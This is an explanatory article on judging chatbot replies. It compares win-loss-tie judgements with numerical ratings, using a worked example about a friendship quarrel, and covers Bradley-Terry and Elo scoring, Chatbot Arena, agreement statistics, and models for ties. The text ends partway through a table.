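# Win-loss-tie comparisons and fine-grained ratings for judging chatbot conversations

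## How are chatbot replies compared and rated?

People who build or study chatbots need to know how good the replies are, but there is no answer key for much of what users type. A request for advice, unlike a sum, has many acceptable replies, some better than others, so a judge has to read and assess them. The judge is either a person (a rater) or a language model instructed to grade other models' output (an LLM judge).

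Judges either compare two replies side by side and record a win, loss or tie, or rate one reply alone on a fixed scale. A rating can be a single overall score or a separate score for each quality, such as accuracy or empathy. The best-known public rankings of chatbots were built from comparisons, which are quick and need little instruction. But a win alone gives little information, and it is unclear how much of the missing information a rating provides.

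### Two replies about a quarrel

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has quarrelled with her best friend. The friend forgot her birthday dinner, and the woman called her selfish. The chatbot asks whether they have spoken since. The woman says they haven't and asks whether she should text first. Two systems (the chatbots or models under test) then each answer that second message.

Reply A reads: "That sounds painful, and it makes sense that you're hurt. It was your birthday and she wasn't there. Before you decide about texting, what do you most want her to understand?"

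Reply B reads: "Yes, text first. You could write: 'I'm sorry I called you selfish. I was hurt that you missed dinner. Can we talk this week?' If she hasn't answered in two days, call her."

Reply A is warmer but leaves her question unanswered. Reply B answers it and gives her words she can send, but offers her no sympathy. A rater who thinks upset people need to feel heard first will prefer A, while another who notices that she asked a yes-or-no question will prefer B. Both can be careful and experienced, and neither has made a mistake, so the judgement is partly subjective. Most judgements of conversation mix this kind of preference with matters of fact. If reply B had told her to apologise for missing the dinner, for example, it would have the story backwards, and a rater who overlooked this would be wrong.

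### Comparisons

In a comparison, the judge sees the conversation so far and two replies, A and B, side by side, then picks A, B or a tie. NVIDIA, which offers a tool for running these comparisons, recommends the method for subjective material, where "there is no ground truth to score against".

A single verdict gives almost no information about the two systems, so evaluators compare their replies to many prompts and count the wins, ties and losses. The simplest summary is the win rate, which is wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. A system with 45 wins, 25 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of (45 + 12.5) / 100, or 57.5%.

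The trouble with a win rate is that it depends on the opponents. A system that wins 57.5% against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins half its comparisons against strong ones. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. It gives every system one strength score and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores. If system A has score a and system B has score b, then

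P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give each system a one-half probability of winning. The evaluator starts with the verdicts, so a program searches for the scores that make those verdicts most probable. If A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, and the difference between their scores, a − b, is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If B also beats a third system, C, in 75 of 100, then A's score is 2.20 above C's, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although no judge has compared the two.

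That prediction is convenient, but it relies on the model's main assumption, that all the systems sit on a single scale from worse to better. If A tends to be warm and C tends to be practical, judges might split evenly between them, and one score per system cannot represent that. The formula also allows only two outcomes, so evaluators commonly enter a tie as half a win and half a loss, though some extended models give ties their own probability.

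Elo scores, which come from chess, use the same curve in different units. (They are usually called "Elo ratings", which is confusing here because the judges compare replies instead of rating them.) *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance that A wins as 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)), where a and b are the scores of A and B. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. The classic Elo procedure updates both scores after every game by adding K × (result − expected result), where K is a step size that the organiser picks. If K is 32 and two systems both have 1000 points, one win moves them to 1016 and 984. The final scores therefore depend somewhat on the order of the votes, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once.

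### Ratings

For a rating, the judge sees the conversation with only reply A and an instruction such as "score from 1 to 10 how well this reply helps the user". The judge might give A a 7, and the same judge or a different one, seeing reply B at another time, might give it an 8. The evaluator then averages each system's scores over all the prompts and ranks the systems by their averages.

A rating such as a 7 scores a reply on its own, without comparing it to another, so its meaning depends on judges using the scale in the same way. One judge may give a 7 to a reply that another gives a 5. Written instructions that say what earns each score (a rubric) reduce such differences but don't eliminate them. Ratings can be converted into win-loss-tie comparisons, since the higher score wins and equal scores tie. Comparisons can't be converted back into ratings, because "B wins" doesn't show whether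 the replies deserved 8 and 7 or 8 and 2.

As the number of systems grows, comparing every pair takes far more judgements than rating each system. For one prompt, k systems need k ratings or k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so six systems need 6 ratings or 15 comparisons, and fifty need 50 or 1,225. To keep the number of comparisons proportional to the number of systems, evaluators can compare each system with one fixed baseline. In Arena-Hard, an automatic test used in the experiments in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), GPT-4 compares each system's answers to 500 hard prompts with answers from a different version of GPT-4. This method doesn't compare the systems directly with each other, so if two of them beat the baseline nearly every time, the test can hardly separate them.

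### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena made comparisons the standard way to evaluate chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues presented both in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), along with the first systematic study of LLM judges. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training LLM judges, still cites both projects as the frameworks that established the approach.

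MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Each question has two turns. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Some questions have a single correct answer, such as one that asks for f(2) when f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, which is 0. Zheng and colleagues collected replies from six systems and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and then had language models judge the same material.

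They tried both procedures. For comparisons, the LLM judge received a question with two answers and had to name the better one or declare a tie. For ratings, it received one answer and had to return a score. A third variant added a reference solution to the prompt, which helped with maths. GPT-4's scores out of 10, averaged over all 160 turns, were 8.99 for GPT-4 itself, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. GPT-4 may have favoured its own answers, but there were too few data to tell. Still, its verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time when ties were excluded, at a small fraction of the cost, and the use of LLM judges spread quickly. Evaluation software now routinely offers both procedures, which are called "Compare Mode" and "Score Mode" in OpenCompass' *Subjective Evaluation Guidance*.

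Chatbot Arena is a public website, open since April 2023, where visitors type any prompt and receive answers from two anonymous systems side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the systems' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they didn't ask for scores because they saw little hope of getting so many different users to apply one grading rubric.

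Later evidence from the site supports them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes, which are in effect crude ratings within a comparison, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

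With dozens of systems, Arena can't collect equal numbers of votes on every pair. It shows more of the pairs whose order is still uncertain and relies on a statistical model to compare the rest. The site first published Elo scores. It switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering (2025). Chiang and colleagues give better statistical estimation as the reason. Arena rescales the results to look like chess scores.

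The scores at the top now lie close together. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in its *AI大模型周榜* (2026), reported the text ranking for the first week of September 2026: Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, and Qwen3.8 Max was 22nd with 1480. On the chess formula, a lead of 27 points gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−27/400)) = 0.54

So the first-placed system would lose about 46 of every 100 decisive votes against the one in 22nd place.

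The site was renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. By the end of June, it had counted more than 82 million votes. It now ranks systems by votes on text, search, documents, images, video and web development. Since June 2026 it has also ranked agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. For agents, it replaces pairwise votes with signals from the work itself, such as whether users approve the result, complain or have to correct it.

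### Checking one judge against another

Whichever procedure they choose, evaluators want to know whether a second judge would have decided the same. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret, but chance agreement can inflate it. Two judges who guess at random among win, loss and tie will agree on a third of the items on average, or half if ties are not allowed.

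Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose a rater and an LLM judge both compare 100 pairs of replies, with these invented results:

| | LLM judge: A wins | LLM judge: tie | LLM judge: B wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: A wins | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater: tie | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Rater: B wins | 4 | 7 | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 8 + 19 = 67 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.67. Each says "A wins" half the time, "tie" a fifth of the time and "B wins" the rest. Judges with those habits who never read the replies would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.38 of the pairs. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of what was available:

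kappa = (0.67 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. If both judges choose A in 90% of two-way comparisons, they would agree 82% of the time by chance alone. Kappa does not identify the causes of the remaining disagreement. In the quarrel example, some of it may come from careless reading and some from an honest difference over what an upset person needs, but both lower kappa in the same way.

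Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two raters, allows for missing ratings, and can give larger disagreements more weight. In the version for numerical scales, disagreement is the square of the difference between two scores, so scores of 7 and 8 for the same reply count as 1, and scores of 3 and 8 count as 25. Plain kappa would treat both pairs as equal mismatches, so alpha is the more natural choice for ratings.

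Rank correlation measures how similarly two judges order all the systems on a leaderboard, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If raters rank four systems A, B, C, D and an LLM judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the two agree on five of the six pairs. Kendall's rank correlation is then (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, while Spearman's, which uses differences in rank, is 0.8. An LLM judge can rank chatbots well and still be a bad guide to which of two replies suits a particular user, because errors in both directions can cancel out over hundreds of prompts.

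A judge may also pick whichever reply is shown first, even when the same two replies are swapped. This tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears is called position bias, and it arises only when replies are judged side by side. Zheng and colleagues found it in every LLM judge they tested. Their remedy was to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, award a win only if the same reply won both times, and record a tie otherwise. This doubles the number of judgements. An alternative that needs no extra judgements is to randomise the order and let the bias average out over many prompts. People can show position bias too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported a bias towards the left-hand answer in votes from a new type of battle, which the site inserts into ordinary chats, and Arena added a term to its Bradley-Terry model to account for it.

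## What does a win, loss or tie leave out?

Suppose a judge reads the two replies about the quarrel and prefers B. The evaluator records "B wins", which doesn't show how much better B was, whether either reply was good, why B won or, in a longer exchange, when B became better.

### What "B wins" doesn't show

A win, loss or tie leaves out the margin, which is how much better one reply is than the other. B's win rate rises by the same amount whether B's advice is slightly more useful than A's or A tells the woman to drop her friend for good. Some wins have almost no margin. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models scored pairs of replies separately on a 10-point scale, and the average gap between the two replies was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. When asked to compare the same replies directly, the models still picked winners, and often picked a different one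 on a repeat run.

Even many votes may not show how much better one reply is than another, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) explain in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. A vote share mostly reflects how easily people can tell which reply is better, not how much the difference matters. The Bradley-Terry model converts vote shares into margins, so 75 wins in 100 become a lead of 1.10. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The vote shares are about equal, so the model assigns both improvements about the same margin.

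A win, loss or tie also leaves out how good the replies are in absolute terms. The judge may call a tie whether both replies comfort the woman and answer her question or both tell her to shame her friend online. Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" vote recovers a little of this information, as does the option "neither response is valid" that raters had in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024).

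Wang and colleagues also show that training on comparisons loses information in reward models, which score replies so that a chatbot can learn from the scores. They trained a reward model on ratings from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, and its scores fell mostly within that range. After further training on comparisons, the scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65 and were meaningful only relative to the score of another reply to the same prompt. A developer can use the ratings model, but not the other, to discard every reply below a certain quality.

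The reasons behind a verdict matter most when the replies have different strengths. Reply A might be as warm as before but get the facts backwards by consoling the woman for missing the dinner, while reply B gets the facts right but sounds cold. A developer who sees only that A lost can't tell whether to work on its accuracy or its advice.

Finally, suppose the woman and each chatbot exchange ten more messages, and the judge compares the two whole conversations. A win for B could mean that B was better throughout, or that the two were level until the eighth message, when A forgot who had missed the dinner. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human comparisons, raters were asked to judge only the last reply in a conversation. This shows where the difference lies, but the verdict doesn't cover the earlier replies.

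A win, loss or tie doesn't record how much better one conversation was, how good either was, or why the judge chose that verdict. A graded comparison, with verdicts such as "slightly better" and "much better", adds the size of the difference. An overall rating of each conversation, such as 7 out of 10, also records how good each one was, but it still leaves out the judge's reasons.

### Winning more often but doing worse on average

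A win, loss or tie leaves out the margin, which can change which system comes out ahead when wins and losses differ in size. Suppose a judge rates systems A and B in ten conversations, and A wins six by 1 point each and loses four by 3 points each. A wins more conversations, but B's average rating is 0.6 points higher.

Win rate of A = 6 / 10 = 60%

Mean difference = (6 × 1 − 4 × 3) / 10 = −0.6 points

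Both figures are correct. The win rate is better for predicting which system will do better in a randomly chosen conversation, while the mean difference shows which system gives better replies on average. Winning more often may be enough for a chatbot that suggests film titles, but for one that talks to people in distress, four bad losses could easily outweigh six narrow wins.

Taking the mean treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale, so that one 3-point loss cancels three 1-point wins. Judges may not use the scale so evenly. In this example, A stays behind as long as each loss is more than 1.5 times the size of each win, so the judge could have exaggerated the losses almost twofold without changing the order.

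Whitfill and Slocum give a more extreme example with three prompts. One model avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other model is better by 0.2 units on each of the remaining two, so it wins two prompts out of three.

They also prove that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always pick the model a developer would prefer. Suppose there are two prompts, and each of two models is better on a different one. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another cares more about the second. The developers agree about which reply is better on each prompt, so they give the same verdicts. Any such method will then choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model.

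The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but Whitfill and Slocum also ran an experiment. Raters saw pairs of models that differed on three prompts. For each prompt, they picked the better reply and said how much they would pay to get it instead of the other, though no money changed hands. They then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on wins and losses. The two methods chose different models in only 48 cases. Training on the amounts led to the preferred model, or one that the rater liked equally, in 44 of those cases, and training on wins and losses did so in 16.

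The margins seldom changed the choice, but when they did, they usually improved it. The same raters gave both the margins and the overall verdicts, so some of the agreement between the two may come from raters trying to be consistent.

### How much information can a verdict carry?

A win, loss or tie can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. A graded comparison with seven levels (much better, better and slightly better in each direction, plus a tie) can carry at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among k options carries the most information, log₂ k bits, when all the options are equally likely.

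A seven-level scale yields at most 2.81 bits per verdict, and only if the judge uses all the levels equally often. Even then, the bits may have nothing to do with quality. A judge who chose levels by rolling a seven-sided die would produce 2.81 bits per verdict but no information about the replies, so a careful judge with only three verdicts would be far more useful.

Judges often bunch their scores, which produces ties. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, examined 480 replies that GPT-4.1-nano had scored and found that 61% of the scores were exactly 0.85. When scores tie, comparing the replies directly can provide more information. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 7,000 pairs of replies in which separate scores tied on about two-thirds of the pairs, while direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although a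 reference measure favoured one reply. For these pairs, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, with 78.5% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they had people rate replies for helpfulness on a five-point scale and also compare them. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Equal scores can mean that two replies are equally good, or that the scale is too coarse to separate them. The unstable winners in *The Coin Flip Judge?* look more like cases of equal quality, but checking this requires an outside reference.

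### What does it cost to keep only the sign?

Even if the judge's scores are accurate and well spread out, an evaluator loses information by keeping only the sign of each difference (whether A scored higher or lower than B). Statisticians can measure this loss by comparing the t-test, which uses the size of every difference, with the sign test, which only counts how many differences favour A.

Let the differences be symmetric around a small true mean μ, with standard deviation σ. Over n conversations, the average difference has a standard error of σ/√n, so it lies about μ√n/σ standard errors from zero. For the sign test, what matters is how many differences sit close to zero, where a small shift can turn a loss into a win. If f is the height of the distribution at its centre, the shift raises A's chance of winning from 1/2 to about 1/2 + μf. The observed share of wins has a standard error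 of about 1/(2√n), so it lies about 2fμ√n standard errors from one-half. Dividing the second distance by the first and squaring gives the relative efficiency of the sign test:

efficiency = (2fσ)² = 4f²σ²

For a normal distribution, f = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the efficiency is 4/(2π) = 2/π, or about 64%. The sign test then needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as much data. Other shapes give different answers:

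| Distribution of differences | Efficiency of the sign test | Signs needed to match 100 exact margins |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2/π = 64% | 157 |
| Logistic (the shape behind the Bradley-Terry curve) | π²/12 = 82% | 122 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 2 = 200% | 50 |

When the rating differences follow a Laplace distribution, the sign test works better than a test based on their average. Most of the differences are small, but a few are very large and can change the average a lot from one sample to the next. The sign test counts each of these as a single win or loss, so they can't dominate the result.

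Margins may also take little extra time to collect. Whitfill and Slocum's raters estimated that stating an amount added 6–10% to the time each judgement took. If the margins were accurate and normally distributed, collecting them would be a much more efficient use of raters' time than collecting 57% more comparisons.

This calculation applies only when the side with the higher mean also wins more often, as happens when the differences are symmetric. In the example with ten conversations, A wins more often but is worse on average. If that pattern continued, more data would make both results clearer.

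### How can A beat B, B beat C and C beat A?

Combining several qualities into one verdict can also produce results that don't fit any ranking. Suppose a third chatbot answers the woman: "Either of you can text first. It's your decision." Call this reply C. A judge might rank the three replies as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A | B | C |
| Practical help | B | C | A |
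| Leaving the choice to her | C | A | B |

B is slightly warmer than C because the message it drafts at least mentions her hurt. C answers her question, though thinly. A doesn't answer it, and B just tells her what to do.

If the judge prefers whichever reply is better on most criteria, A beats B because it is better on warmth and choice, B beats C because it is better on warmth and practical help, and C beats A because it is better on practical help and choice. Every reply loses to another, although the judge applies the same rule each time. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three replies the same score and predict each reply in a pair to win half the time, but this judge would always pick the same winner in each pair.

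Ratings can't form a cycle, because numbers have an order. Suppose each of three replies is best on one criterion, middle on another and worst on a third. With 3 points for best, 2 for middle and 1 for worst, each reply totals 6. The three-way tie shows that the evaluator has to decide which criteria matter more.

LLM judges can produce cycles. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, had Qwen3-14B compare several replies to each of 100 prompts, using a checklist of requirements written for that prompt. The judge considered either the whole checklist at once or one item at a time. Cycles were frequent with both methods when there were enough replies to compare. Judging the items separately reduced cycles but didn't eliminate them, so merging criteria can't be the only cause. The judge was also inconsistent on single items.

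### Are the discarded margins mostly noise?

Leaving out the margin matters little if judges can't measure it. A judge may see clearly that B is better than A but be unsure whether it is 1 point better or 3. In the example with ten conversations, system A's deficit depends on the size of its four losses. If those 3-point margins were guesses, the mean of −0.6 would be unreliable, but the win rate would still be 60%.

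Sood argues for win rates using the scores GPT-4.1-nano gave to 480 replies. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with scores from GPT-5, the reference judge. But when GPT-4.1-nano gave two replies different scores, GPT-5 also preferred the higher-scoring one 73.6% of the time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that LLM judges barely disagreed about which of 12 systems won, but disagreed much more when they scored replies from 0 to 5.

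Sood's figures are weaker support than they look. The 73.6% leaves out all pairs with equal scores, and counting those as half right lowers it to 64%. Two normally distributed sets of scores with a correlation of 0.39 would agree on about 63% of pairs anyway, so the signs of the score differences are no more accurate than expected from such poor scores. Most of the pairs also compare replies to different prompts. Only 49 pairs answered the same prompt, and GPT-4.1-nano tied 23 of them and got 22 of the other 26 right. Sood accepts that win rates are not enough for setting safety thresholds or weighing costs against benefits.

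People also find it hard to agree on margins. Wang and colleagues' raters chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. Their agreement was 0.489 on a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. This filter removes disagreement by design, so the rise is weak evidence of how well the raters agreed.

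Training experiments offer a better test, because a reward model should gain nothing from the stated strength of a preference if it is pure noise. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using it. When they required a larger gap between the two scores for pairs rated "much better", the model's accuracy on a standard test stayed at 91.5%. Accuracy rose to 92.7% when they instead gave those pairs three times the weight of "slightly better" pairs. The labels did contain useful information, but the benefit depended on how the researchers used them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises both methods because the numbers attached to the labels are arbitrary. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, used 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference, without any model of how people choose between the labels.

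Other results are just as mixed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons that each had verdicts from four raters. Adding the raters' own labels for the strength of their preference, "slight" or "clear", improved a reward model by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Inferring strength from how far the raters agreed improved it by 3.0 points. This favours the simple verdict in one way, since collecting several verdicts on the same pair revealed more about strength than asking raters for it did. But this method needs several raters per pair, and they can agree just as much about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice.

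In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained chatbots directly on pairs of better and worse replies. One method required a larger gap between the two replies when the preference was stronger, and the other used the same pairs but ignored preference strength. With 1 billion parameters, the first method made no real difference, and its chatbot won about 50.5% of comparisons against the other. With 8 billion parameters, it won 58.1% on one set of prompts and 54.8% on another.

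Judges may find it easier to compare margins than to put numbers on them. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a judge two pairs of replies and asking which pair has the bigger difference. In the quarrel example, a judge could say that the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between a kind reply and an insult, without scoring either gap. Chatbots trained on such judgements won 62.4% of comparisons with a chatbot trained on wins and losses alone. Those trained on numerical margins won 61.3%, so the difference is too small to tell which method is better. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the judgements, on a smaller set of pairs, the difference was larger, at 62.2% against 56.9%. All the judgements came from language models, so these experiments don't show whether people would find the question easier too.

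## What does a tie mean, and how should it be counted?

In three sets of Chatbot Arena votes that Tang and colleagues examined, 30–40% of votes picked no winner. Evaluators usually count these ties as half a win for each system, which treats the two as equally good. But judges also call ties for other reasons, so some ties are not evidence that the systems are equal.

### What can a tie mean?

A judge may call a tie between two replies for several reasons. The replies may be equally good, as when both give the same correct date for a battle. One may be better, but by too little for the judge to notice. In the quarrel example, the judge may see clear differences but feel that A's warmth and B's practical advice cancel out, which depends on how much weight the judge gives to each. Both replies may be bad. The judge may also not know enough to tell which of two medical answers is right, or may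 not care enough to decide.

A developer should respond differently to each kind of tie. If the two systems are equally good, the developer can use the cheaper one. If both are bad, neither is good enough to use. If their strengths cancel out, it may make sense to offer users both. If the judge couldn't tell which was better, the developer needs a better judge.

Arena's votes show why "tie" and "both are bad" need separate labels. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes became more common for unchanged models, but ordinary ties did not. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in each of 14 pairs of models with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, replacing wins and losses. An evaluator who merged the two labels would have seen ties increase and might have wrongly concluded that the models were becoming more alike.

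### How do ties arise?

When raters can choose "tie" directly, the number of ties depends on their instructions. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), raters are told to choose "Tie" only for two replies of comparably high quality, and "Both Fail" for two that don't adequately answer the request. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters could reject both replies only if each deserved one of the two lowest helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues told raters who found two replies otherwise equal to prefer the shorter one. The same two replies could therefore count as a tie in one dataset and a narrow win in another.

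Other ties come from equal ratings. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In 99% of the sets of four replies to the same prompt, at least two replies shared the top score. GPT-5's scores tied about four times as often as the reference scores did, so most of these ties came from its coarse scoring. Ties are less common in some other data. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training chatbots with ties, found identical scores in 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a collection of replies scored by language models.

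A comparison can also count as a tie when an LLM judge picks a winner both times but changes its pick after the evaluator swaps the order. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared search results in both orders, and between 24% and just over 45% of the pairs ended as ties, depending on the model. Flips were more common when the two results were closer in relevance, as one would expect if the judge couldn't tell them apart. But position bias can also cause flips. A judge that always picked the first reply would produce only ties, however much the replies differed.

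Evaluators have tried other ways of settling these flips. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random, which on average has the same effect as giving each side half a win but adds noise. *TrustJudge* (2025) adds up the judge's probabilities from the two orders. If the judge gives A 60%, B 30% and a tie 10% when A comes first, but A 35%, B 55% and a tie 10% when B comes first, the two verdicts conflict. The totals are 95 for A, 85 for B and 20 for a tie, so A wins.

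A third option is to fall back on ratings. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) did this with M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained to judge. The judge first compares two replies in both orders. If it picks the same reply twice, that reply wins. If not, the judge rates each reply separately using the same rubric, and the higher rating wins. Only equal ratings count as a tie. In the quarrel example, if the judge picked whichever reply came first and then rated A 7 and B 8, B would win.

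The fallback needs two extra judgements, but only for disputed pairs, and because it rates each reply alone, the order of the replies can't affect the ratings. However, many disputed pairs will be close, and for those the rule counts a one-point difference in ratings as a full win, even though it may be noise. The main experiments by Huang and colleagues don't show how much the fallback helps, because they instead test discarding prompts that produce many inconsistent verdicts.

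### Why can A tie with B, and B with C, when A beats C?

If two replies are exactly equal in quality, anything that ties with one should tie with the other. That doesn't follow if a tie means only that the judge noticed no difference. Economists had generally assumed that a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption because people can't detect every small difference.

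*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's example of 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. But a person who likes one cube better than five will prefer the first cup to the last, so a chain of 400 ties doesn't make the first and last cups equal.

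Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. In its simplest form, every reply has a quality q, and the judge has a fixed threshold δ, the smallest difference that the judge can notice:

A beats B if q(A) > q(B) + δ

A ties with B if the difference is δ or less, in either direction

If the threshold for a tie is 0.5, a reply with a quality of 7.8 ties with one at 7.4, which ties with one at 7.0, but the first beats the last. Sorting systems into groups of equals by linking every pair that ties is therefore a mistake, since it can put a system in the same group as one it beats.

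Treating such a pattern as an error can also be a mistake. Huang and colleagues call it a contradiction, and their filter counts it as a cycle, although a judge who followed Luce's rule perfectly would produce it. They found that prompts with more cycles produced less accurate rankings of the systems. But their count combines this pattern with full cycles, which contain no ties, so the finding doesn't show that ties caused the lower accuracy.

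Unnoticed differences can produce full cycles as well if the judge considers several qualities, as *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) shows. Suppose three replies have these true qualities:

| Reply | Warmth | Practical help |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 7 |
| Y | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 8 | 5 |

The judge notices a 1-point difference in practical help but needs more than 2 points to notice a difference in warmth, and adds up the differences it notices. X is 1 point more helpful than Y, and Y is 2 points warmer than X. The judge notices only the difference in help, so X beats Y by 1 point. Y beats Z in the same way. But Z is 4 points warmer than X and only 2 points less helpful. The judge notices both differences, so Z beats X by 2 points.

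### Should evaluators drop ties, split them or model them?

The system in the first section with 45 wins, 25 ties and 30 losses had a win rate of 57.5%, with ties counted as half a win. If the evaluator drops the ties, the win rate is 45 / 75, or 60%. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, a public leaderboard, calculates its win rates this way. Dropping the ties makes the system's estimated advantage larger, but the evidence that it is better than its opponents is almost equally strong under both rules, since both win rates are about 1.8 standard errors above 50%.

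The gap grows when ties are common. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, a paper on chess results, compares two records:

| Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half a win | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 24 | 67% | 67% |
| 32 | 32 | 8 | 67% | 80% |

Ties can mean that two systems are closely matched, in which case dropping them makes the result look too one-sided. But ties can also come from prompts so easy that any system would succeed. Those ties don't show which system is stronger, and counting each one as half a win for both systems makes them look too similar.

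*Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (Macrì Demartino, Egidi and Torelli, 2024) lists some other simple fixes, such as counting a tie as a win for both sides or for neither. None of these predicts how often ties will happen. Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model do, by adding one parameter for ties. They convert each earlier score to a strength by raising e to that score, so a system A with score a has strength s(A) = e^a. Without ties, A's chance of beating B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

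Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, has a parameter η of at least 1:

P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + η s(B))

P(B wins) = s(B) / (s(B) + η s(A))

P(tie) = (η² − 1) s(A) s(B) / [(s(A) + η s(B)) (s(B) + η s(A))]

If the strengths are 2 and 1 and η is 2, A wins with probability 2/4 = 0.50, B wins with probability 1/5 = 0.20, and they tie with probability 6/20 = 0.30. The model is in effect Luce's threshold with noise added. In a noisy comparison on the score scale, either side wins if it leads by more than ln η, here 0.69, and otherwise they tie.

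Davidson's model, from 1970, has a parameter ν of at least 0. All three probabilities have the same denominator:

D = s(A) + s(B) + ν √(s(A) s(B))

P(A wins) = s(A) / D

P(B wins) = s(B) / D

P(tie) = ν √(s(A) s(B)) / D

With strengths of 2 and 1 and ν equal to 1, D is about 4.41, so A wins with probability 0.45, B wins with probability 0.23, and they tie with probability 0.32. Wins and losses keep the 2-to-1 ratio of the strengths, whereas in Rao and Kupper's model the ratio is 2.5 to 1. The models differ more when one system is much stronger:

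| Strengths of A and B | Rao-Kupper, η = 2 (win, loss, tie) | Davidson, ν = 1 (win, loss, tie) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.23, 0.32 |
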